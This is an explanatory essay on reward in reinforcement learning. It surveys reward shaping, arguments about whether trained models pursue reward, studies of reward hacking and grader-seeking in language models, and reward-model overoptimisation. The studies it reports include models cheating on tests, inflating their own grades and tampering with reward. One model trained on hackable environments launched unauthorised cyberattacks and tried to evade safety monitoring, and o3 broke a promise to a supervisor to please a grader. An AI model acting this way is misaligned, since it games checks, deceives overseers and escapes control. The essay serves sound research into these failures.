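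Most participants (83%) talked about how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up. One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the learner at the water, but still submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state. It failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

Potential-based shaping would have avoided this problem. It would give a bonus when the learner quenched its thirst and take the bonus back when the thirst returned, so further drinking would earn nothing.

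A reward can also express the right goal but work poorly for training. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for the game and ranked them by how well the learner stayed fed. When they changed the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.07). The study used only one simple game, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other tasks.

### A teaching signal or something worth pursuing?

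*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which mainly concerns people and animals, describes a tension between two roles we expect reward to play. Reward has to be a simple signal, such as the taste of sugar, that can update what a learner expects. It is also supposed to be what the learner is ultimately trying to get, which for people might include truth or their children's happiness.

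If reward is the innate signal itself, then love and science are only ways of triggering it, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. If reward is achieving our adult goals, we need to explain how we learned those goals, because learning needs a target and the goals were supposed to provide it.

De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about what is valuable. Light on the retina helps us judge how far away an object is, but the light is not the distance itself. In the same way, a pleasant taste can be evidence that food is good for us, and learning that a doughnut has 600 calories can make us want it less. Pressing the button would only produce misleading evidence. The proposal depends on the mind representing some underlying quantity of value, which De Font-Reaulx defines in the talk by its role in motivation rather than by anything we can measure.

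Reward models partly fit this account, because their scores are fallible evidence about what people want. But the policy gradient treats the score as the quantity to maximise, even if the designers see it as evidence, and has no separate estimate of value against which to check a suspicious score. This does not establish what the trained network itself pursues.

### More, but never enough

A learned score gives training a direction because it ranks outputs and sets how much higher one scores than another. That is enough for a goal in the sense used by the reward hypothesis. *Three Dogmas* quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook, which describes a learner as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives", whether or not it ever reaches the maximum.

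The highest possible score is the success condition only if somebody put that condition into the reward, as with a verifier or the grid that subtracts 1 point per step. A score of 5 from a reward model doesn't even show whether a 6 is possible.

You can always turn a success condition into a score, as a unit test does. To turn scores into a success condition, you have to choose a cut-off, and scores of 2, 3 and 5 don't make a cut-off of 3 more correct than one of 5.

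## Does the trained system adopt the reward as its own goal?

A reward can rank outcomes well enough to count as a goal, but the trained policy may still pursue something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a famous case in which a video-game agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right.

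### Turner's argument

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that systems trained by reinforcement learning generally don't pursue reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which apply the reward only after the policy has acted. A high reward changes the network so that the computations that led to the action are more likely to recur in similar situations.

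Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it drops rubbish into a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing the rubbish, the gripper and the bin, so training strengthens computations about those things, and the network doesn't have to represent the button.

The robot might later learn what the button does and be able to press it. But its decisions would still come from the computations that training had strengthened, which deal with rubbish. It could even predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and so put less rubbish in the bin, which would give a robot that pursues tidiness a reason to leave the button alone.

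Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet few people make that their main aim.

Textbook proofs show that some algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that the algorithm eventually takes every situation and action into account. Under that assumption, every learner would end up seeking out an extremely rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world. A real learner tries only some of the possible actions, so it may never take the drug.

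Turner also argues that a reward function is a schedule for strengthening behaviour, not a measure of how good outcomes are. A useful reward can therefore differ from the true value of an outcome. For example, a designer can give the robot a bonus for approaching the bin without thinking that standing near a bin is valuable. This is compatible with the theorems about which goals a reward can express, because a network trained on a reward that expresses a goal perfectly can still learn something else.

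### A hundred dogs and no biscuits

Sam Ringer makes much the same argument by comparing reinforcement learning to selective breeding, where others often compare it to giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. In Ringer's version, you tell a hundred dogs to sit, breed from those that do and kill the rest. You eventually get a dog that sits on command without ever giving any dog a biscuit.

The comparison is loose, because training adjusts one network instead of choosing among many. But it correctly describes where the score goes. In GRPO, for example, a program computes the scores after the policy has finished writing, and the policy never receives them as input.

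On this view, the coin result is unsurprising because "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour the rule the designers intended.

Ringer applies the same reasoning to deception. If people can be fooled into approving a misleading answer, training will make such answers more likely, even in a model that doesn't pursue approval. Ringer accepts that training could also select a policy with an internal goal close to human approval, and that such a policy might deceive people to achieve it. But that goal would be a result of training, and we can't assume it from the start.

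### Why training might produce reward-seekers anyway

Suppose some of the tests used to train a coding model contain mistakes and reject correct code. On those problems, a policy that aims to write correct code earns less reward than one that predicts what the tests check and writes code to pass them. Critics of Turner argue that gradient descent should therefore favour pursuing reward in any system that understands its situation well enough. Pursuing the task would earn as much only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which is rare.

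Training on varied tasks could add to the pressure on a system to adopt the reward as its goal, because working out how a score is calculated can help with mazes, sonnets and software, whereas recognising rubbish helps only with tidying. *Physics of RL* uses toy models to formalise this idea, which depends on learning in one environment carrying over to others.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal. A policy with an unrelated goal would first have to work out that scoring well serves that goal, whereas a reward-seeker can skip that step. But the same argument applies to goals similar to reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that a policy might instead pursue reinforcement of each separate action, which is not quite the same as a high score for the whole attempt.

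Some systems also plan for reward explicitly. Before each move, the game-playing program AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and picks a move with a high estimated chance of winning. Turner's main claim doesn't cover algorithms that plan with a model of their environment, and Turner doubts that a search guided by a network's estimates amounts to pursuing reward.

An algorithm that doesn't plan can still produce a network that adjusts its behavior when rewards change, which is called *meta-learning*. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, and the two rewards occasionally swap. A network with no memory that learned to pull the left lever will keep pulling it after a swap. But researchers can give a network a memory and include its past rewards in its input. After a swap, that network might pull the wrong lever five times and then switch to the other, even though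 its parameters stay fixed.

Ringer's point doesn't apply to that network, because the network receives its rewards as input. Most language models don't receive their training scores as input, but a coding model that can run tests and read the results comes close to doing so.

Language models also differ from Turner's robot in that they have read about reinforcement learning before being trained with it. They may therefore already produce reasoning about reward, which training can then strengthen. Turner later accepted this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

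### Cheating without wanting the score

Language models often exploit mistakes in their tests, which many people took as evidence against Turner. Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test outputs into its code. In *reward optimisation*, a model tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that calculates it. Turner argues that nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, and cites an Anthropic experiment that encouraged a model to tamper with its reward function, which it did in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

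A model can learn to inflate its own grades without adopting reward as its goal. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), a model writes an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade becomes its reward. If its answer deserves 0.6, the model earns 0.6 by grading honestly but can earn 1 by writing 1, as it could even for nonsense. The experiments found the grade inflation that this predicts. Because training reinforces the action of writing "1", the inflation would appear whether or not the model represented reward at all.

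A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether reward is its goal either. "To get higher reward, I should do X" could express a desire for reward itself, but it could also express a desire for reward as a means to another goal, be loose wording for doing well, or imitate stories about AI.

We can only tell these possibilities apart in situations where they lead to different actions. Suppose the robot's bin was always in a blue room during training. The robot now knows about each change listed in the table and gets no further training.

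| What the robot pursues | The button stops working | The bin moves to a red room | The robot can press the button itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score | It stops tidying | It tidies in the red room | It presses the button |
| The task | It keeps tidying | It tidies in the red room | It keeps tidying |
| Taking rubbish to blue rooms | It keeps going to the blue room | It still goes to the blue room | It keeps going to the blue room |

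All three robots would have scored equally well in training. Turner's test for a reward optimiser resembles the last column. The system must reliably choose reward over completing the task when it can get only one, and it must try to influence the reward signal itself.

### Old goals in new mazes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when features that appeared together in training later appear separately. They trained 108 agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Of these, 96 then had a second stage of training with a red or black object as the goal. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair.

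The agents chose fairly consistently between two new objects, even though training had never rewarded such a choice. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, using the same kind of formula that reward models use for human choices. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the rest.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, probably because image networks of this type pick up shapes more readily. The agents were also still somewhat drawn to the features of their first goal after training on another.

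Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the values of a goal's features until they add up to a fixed total. In a simplified version, suppose the total is 4 and both features learn equally fast. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a black cross, "cross" already supplies 2 of the 4 points, and the two features split the other 2 equally, so "cross" rises to 3 and "black" to 1. The agent now values a red cross at 5 and a black cross at 4, so it prefers its old goal to the one it has just trained on.

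The full model predicted the agents' preferences fairly well, though a version that ignored the order of the training stages did nearly as well. The study used one type of network and one training run per agent. It can't test whether agents pursue reward, because the mazes contained no grader or button separate from the objects. But it shows that an agent can have consistent preferences that its reward didn't specify.

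### What cheating in training leads to

Training on exploitable rewards can make models cheat on new tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. They then gave it programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass the tests only by cheating. Its cheating rate on one set of these problems rose from 3% to 38%.

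The researchers had also trained copies of the model to follow a written constitution, which included a rule against gaming evaluations. These copies still learned to cheat on coding tasks, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. They did cheat less than the ordinary model on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful".

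In another experiment, they rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Within 60 training steps, its rate of harmful answers to new requests in that form rose from 8% to 82%. The rate rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, but hardly at all for requests rewritten as stories. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens behaviour in similar situations, and doesn't require the model to have a general desire for a high score.

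A larger experiment at Anthropic gives more support to the opposing view. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes Hacker-Opus, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers trained on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. When nothing drew attention to a reward or a grader, it appeared to behave well.

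The researchers call Hacker-Opus a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", a term from Carlsmith, a philosopher who classified the motives that training might produce. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. The researchers found no evidence that Hacker-Opus tried to preserve itself or gain reward beyond the current episode.

Turner predicted that something close to this would not arise spontaneously, and the tampering is hard to explain as an unintended way of doing the task. But the researchers chose the environments because they were hackable, so the result is good evidence that heavily reinforced cheating can produce reward-seeking, and weaker evidence that ordinary training does.

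### Models that write about their graders

OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 reasoned about grading and oversight more often over a stage of training that aimed only at capability, including in scenarios where its answers didn't get longer. In alignment tests, the share of answers that mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tasks. The model also increasingly searched its surroundings for a grading program.

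The model didn't always behave worse when it reasoned more about graders. In a scenario where it could give a safety board false survey answers, its reasoning about oversight increased, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no clear overall change. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* re-examines the published transcripts and questions OpenAI's interpretation of them.

A drop in such reasoning is also hard to interpret. In a scenario about falsifying logs, this reasoning appeared in 54.9% of answers before safety training and in 2.7% of the released model's answers, while the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Safety training may have changed the model's reasons for acting, or taught it not to write them down.

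A model's internal activity can provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (safety reports on its models) describe signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. These signs appeared in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model was using that representation to score well at least some of the time.

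### Changing a model's beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues ran a test similar to the broken button case. They changed what a model believed its grader rewarded and measured whether its behaviour changed to match. To change the belief, they trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described the grader's preferences but not how AI models behaved.

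Telling a model only what the grader likes isn't enough, because the model may infer that users like the same thing. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. In one experiment, the first copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the second learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

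| Version of o3, before safety training | Broke its promise when the grader wanted task completion | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in capability training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in capability training | 87% | 9% |

The late version usually sided with the grader in both cases, even when the leadership wanted otherwise. The gap also widened in a scenario about falsifying reports.

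The researchers repeated the test with choices that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law. Its choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of those other authorities, so it is unlikely that later versions were just more easily influenced by the documents.

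The tests also included two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one choice of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points in the original to 15 in the cheating version. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the effect seems broader than a habit of using particular cheats.

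This is better evidence of reward-seeking than cheating or written reasoning, because it shows that a belief about the grader affects what the model does. But the evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended belief. The definition of reward-seeking is also broader than Turner's, since it includes models that follow a grader's preferences even if they would never tamper with the score.

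### Reward as an end or a means

A model might pursue reward for its own sake, or because scoring well protects some other goal, for instance by preventing developers from changing it. Højmark and colleagues' test can't distinguish between these motives.

In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a prompt asks for an odd or even number while a hint indicates that the grader rewards the opposite. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. It sometimes did so even when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning. In those cases, it often seemed to reason that the warning was a bluff.

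One commenter on this result argued that such open gaming suggests the model aims only for the current score, since a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid revealing itself. The reply was that training had not yet penalised this gaming, so a model with a hidden goal would have had little reason to avoid it.

Researchers could separate the two motives by convincing a model that the grader's score can't affect its training or deployment. A model that values the score itself should still try to please the grader, while one that uses the score to protect another goal would have no reason to. Making the model believe this is difficult. When Højmark and colleagues stated a conflict between the grader and the user directly in the prompt, a model sometimes sided with the user, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

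## How far can a learner follow a learned score before quality falls?

A reward model learns from comparisons between outputs that an earlier policy wrote. Training then moves the policy towards higher-scoring outputs, which look less and less like the ones people compared. Suppose the earlier policy wrote very short answers, so the longer answer was usually better. The reward model may learn that longer is always better. At first this helps, but once the policy writes three pages where one would do, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a similar example and reports that policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better.

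*Overoptimisation* means training past the point where quality stops rising with the score. A developer cannot tell from the learned score alone when training has reached that point.

### A large model in place of people

Tracking quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, or *proxies*, on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

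They optimised either by best-of-N sampling, with the proxy picking the answer, or by reinforcement learning with PPO. They measured how far the result had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, using natural logarithms. The gain in gold score followed these formulas:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

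A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper fall. Both numbers depend on the proxy. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, best-of-N gives these results:

| d | KL divergence | Answers per prompt (N) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero. This happens at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gain is α²/(4β) = 0.8. Beyond that point the gain falls, so choosing among 22,000 answers is no better than choosing among 6.

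For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks when log d = α/β − 1. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.09 when d is 2.72 and returns to zero when d is 7.39. The formula can't be right at the very start of training, where it implies an infinite slope. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N did for a similar gain, so d is a poor way to compare the two methods.

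The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. The researchers tried only two policy sizes. The larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 attempts, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment can't show how far either model departs from human judgement.

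Quality can fall even without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for length didn't prevent the fall in quality.

### Why the top scorer is overrated

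If a hundred summaries are equally good and their scores differ only because the reward model makes errors, the top scorer is the one whose score is most inflated. Auctions have the same problem, called the *winner's curse*, in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

Usually both quality and error vary. If they are independent and each follows a bell curve, then on average

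quality above average = score above average × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is only about 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points are error.

But in this formula, a higher score still means higher expected quality, so errors of this kind can make expected quality rise more slowly than the score but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, so they suspect that the proxies became less reliable on outputs unlike their training data.

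*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) constructs a proxy that agrees with the true score except among its highest-scoring outputs, where a higher proxy score means a lower true one. If this faulty region is the top 5% of outputs, at least one of 5 attempts will land there 23% of the time, and best-of-N will pick it. With 50 attempts, the chance rises to 92%. Beyond that point, more attempts mostly lead best-of-N to pick outputs with higher proxy scores and lower true scores.

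Quality doesn't always fall when a learner follows an imperfect score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, for example, that a constant error doesn't change which outputs score highest. Khalaf and colleagues list four patterns: quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem that any bounded measure of quality changes direction at most once is too broad. If true quality goes up and down several times between low-scoring and high-scoring outputs, it could also peak several times as the learner follows the score further.

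The effect of a verifier's errors depends heavily on their type. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Another experiment used arithmetic tasks and a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. A policy can learn to exploit this checker by writing "python", but it can't learn to cause random errors. Random errors can still be harmful, as a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

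### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but couldn't find a neat rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

so whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

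The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others. In the paper's simplified model, where each answer's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve, a learner can do no better than find the best of those answers. The best of 100 draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above.

The researchers tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With 500 times as much data, √log M rises by only 40%. A curve based on √log M explained 95–99% of the variation in peak gold score. A curve based on log M did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish quickly. The experiments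 selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and no people supplied labels.

### When new wording reverses a preference

Some reward model errors depend on wording, which makes them easy for a learner to reach. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used two methods to test this on pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked correctly.

The first method finds the five words or word-pieces in each answer that most affect the score. GPT-4o then rewrites those parts without changing the meaning. These steps repeat until the worse answer scores higher, up to 15 times. The second method adds a sentence to each answer, such as a warning that the better one may be harmful and an assurance that the worse one is safe. It tries up to five such pairs of sentences.

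The researchers used pairs from a harmlessness dataset and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw false answers. The table shows how many of the correct rankings they reversed.

| Reward model | Harmlessness, reworded | Harmlessness, sentences added | TruthfulQA, reworded | TruthfulQA, sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 41% | 36% | 63% | 85% |
| Skywork, 4 billion parameters | 38% | 33% | 64% | 72% |
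| Beaver, 7 billion parameters | 53% | 76% | 60% | 99% |

These rates come from a deliberate search for failures, so ordinary rewording would reverse far fewer rankings. The added sentences also make claims about the answers that a human reader might reasonably take into account. The three models ranked only 14–28% of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly before any changes, well below chance, so those columns describe a small and unusual set. The first column is the best evidence, and there a reworded answer could still reverse 38–53% of correct rankings.

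Reinforcement learning is also a search, since it tries many wordings and reinforces the ones that score well. In one case Gupta and Joshi report, a policy trained with rewards from a model that scores reasoning steps lost 43% of its reward gain when its answers were rephrased.

The instability study also tested a repair that adjusts the score using patterns in the reward model's internal activity. For the larger Skywork model on the harmlessness pairs, the repair restored 81% of the rankings reversed by added sentences, but only 21% of those reversed by rewording. It restored 69% when the added sentences were of a kind the repair hadn't been trained on.

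### Can any proxy be safe to maximise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would value twice as much. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. Leaving out the kitchen can give equal scores to choices the owner values differently, but it never ranks a worse choice above a better one.

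The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy scores them 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a learner can use any policy, including random ones, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, and the other gives every policy the same value and so teaches nothing. Restricting the learner to policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help. The result is relevant to language models because they choose their outputs at random.

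Useful unhackable proxies can exist when there are only finitely many policies to choose from, such as a few saved versions of a model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by excluding some special cases. But neither theorem shows how to find such a proxy without knowing the true reward.

The impossibility result shows only that some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, not that training will make that change or that the loss will be large. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from earlier work, under which a proxy that tracks the true reward reasonably well is hackable only if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If maximising a proxy ended at d = 3 in the best-of-N example, the proxy would not count as hackable,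 because the gain in true reward would be past its peak but still positive.

### Stopping before the fall

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves, worked much like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but no better gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

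Aouad and colleagues suggest increasing the KL limit in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, 500 times as many comparisons would justify adding only about 6.2, the natural log of 500, to the limit. The rule describes how the limit should grow, but finding the right level for a particular reward model still requires an independent measure of quality.

Khalaf and colleagues choose N, the number of outputs that best-of-N picks from, by taking a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores and calculating where true quality peaks. The true scores could come from a stronger model that is too expensive to use all the time. They also tried a softer version of best-of-N that favours high scorers without always choosing the top one. When the proxy was wrong only about its top 5% of outputs, tuning this version gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N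 once N reached about 50. If a proxy is wrong throughout, the best setting gives its scores no weight.

### Averaging several reward models

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, so an answer that one model overrates may get lower scores from the others. If the errors are independent, averaging nine models cuts the error variance to a ninth. In the earlier example, where quality and error had equal variance, the share of a high score that reflects quality would rise from 50% to 90%.

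But models often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges were worth only about two independent votes. With two independent votes, the share would be 67%. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, conclude from earlier research that ensembles make reward models more robust but still leave weaknesses that a policy can exploit.

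In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested ensembles of reward models from successive rounds of training. Averaging models with 70 million parameters each was little better than using the latest one alone. Ensembles of 160-million-parameter models did much better, but the most reliable approach was still to train one reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.

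### Asking again about new outputs

Collecting new comparisons addresses the cause of the problem more directly, because people judge the kinds of outputs the policy now produces. A check that worked on early outputs can fail on later ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a verifier without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that the gain would rise by βd log k if training covered the same total distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. In the reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 2.72 from 1.09 to 2.59. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add together.

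In each of four rounds, Wolf and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter gold model compare answers to 1,000 instructions. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but improvements levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. At KL divergences above about 200, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the gold scores of fourth-round policies stayed above zero.

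Part of this benefit came from having more data, since pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked best. But using only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round, so which outputs people compare matters too.

The most reliable method started each round from the original policy and used only the improved reward model. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test the prediction by Gao and colleagues, which assumes that each round continues from the last. When the researchers continued from the previous policy, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a newer reward model. By then its outputs had become less varied, so training had fewer alternatives to reinforce.

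## How do skilled people improve without a picture of success, and is reward learning like that?

Collecting new comparisons during training only helps if people can tell better from worse in outputs unlike any they have judged before. They often can, even when they couldn't describe the best output. Practised people in many fields have this ability, which we can call *skill judgement*. Tennis players use it to correct a swing, and tailors to alter a suit.

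In *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, the Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argues that people can get steadily better at something without a picture of success in mind. He takes the idea from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher who studied perception as people experience it, and connects it to reinforcement learning.

### The right distance from a painting

Every picture in a gallery has a distance from which you see it best. If you stand too close, you lose sight of the whole, and if you stand too far away, you lose the details. People usually move to a good spot without thinking about it, and they don't have to know the distance beforehand. This is Merleau-Ponty's example of *maximal grip*, the tendency to adjust what we are doing until our situation feels right.

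Dreyfus adds the example of a tennis swing. A beginner tries to follow rules, such as watching the ball and keeping the racket perpendicular to the court. An expert feels more as if the arm moves into position by itself in response to the ball and the opponent. The racket ends up at a good angle even if the expert couldn't say what that angle is. When the swing is slightly off, the expert feels a tension that eases as the swing improves. Dreyfus holds that the player senses only whether the swing is getting closer to the best one or further from it, and couldn't represent the best one even if they tried.

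Such a player has *conditions of improvement* instead of success conditions. MacAvoy explains in a review of *Skillful Coping*, a collection of Dreyfus's papers, that the player responds to a release of tension when an action goes better, which is much harder to put into words than a goal. Similarly, a reader's preference between two essays indicates which is better without specifying what success is, as a unit test would.

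Merleau-Ponty also compares skilled movement to a soap bubble. A misshapen film becomes a sphere because each bit of soap responds to the forces next to it, although nothing in the soap represents a sphere. So a process can reach an end state without representing it, but this doesn't show that tennis players work that way. The comparison also doesn't explain how players improve, because a bubble can't get better with practice.

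Dreyfus's main evidence is a description of how people learn. A new driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. That rule makes the car stall on a hill, so the driver learns to listen for the engine racing or straining. An expert who takes an exit too fast just lifts a foot off the accelerator and brakes. Drivers meet more kinds of situations than anyone could list, so Dreyfus concludes that experts don't rely on rules. But his description is mostly evidence about what skill feels like, and a driver could be following rules without noticing.

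In a note, Dreyfus limits the claim to absorbed action that is going smoothly. It applies best to basic skills for getting around in the world, and he accepts that conversation doesn't seem to be a matter of reducing tension. Writing a summary or judging an essay is probably more like a conversation than a tennis swing, so we should be careful about applying the account to language models or to the people who rate them.

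### Is "better" a kind of success?

John Searle, a colleague of Dreyfus's at Berkeley, rejected the distinction between improvement and success. He analysed actions in terms of *conditions of satisfaction*, meaning what must be true for people to have done what they intended. In *The Phenomenological Illusion* (2005), he argued that a condition always requires something to be the case, such as that this swing is better than the last one. A player who tries to make a better swing can succeed or fail, so on Searle's view conditions of improvement are conditions of satisfaction, and skilled action does have a goal.

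Searle agrees that a player needn't know in advance what a perfect swing will feel like. He counts anything with conditions of satisfaction as a representation, so players can have one without having sentences or pictures in their heads. In his view, Dreyfus wrongly assumes that a goal must be absent if nobody experiences it. Walking to the door absent-mindedly feels different from concentrating on every step, but both are intentional and can fail.

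The two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus accepts that actions have conditions of satisfaction in a minimal logical sense, and denies only that the person must have them in mind. White's *Hubert Dreyfus* describes a distinction that supports this reading. The philosopher Joseph Rouse separates the question of whether concepts actually play a part in a performance from the question of whether it makes sense to assess the performance by them. Dreyfus's arguments address the first question, so they don't limit how we can assess a swing.

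Searle's point also holds for reward training. In the example with three drafts, we could say a draft succeeds if it scores above the policy's average. Draft B met that condition in the first round and failed it in the next, although its score hadn't changed. So "better than usual" is a condition a draft can meet, but it doesn't describe a good draft. Somebody or something still has to recognise which drafts are better, and Searle's argument doesn't explain how people do that, which was Dreyfus's question.

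### Experts who aim and reflect

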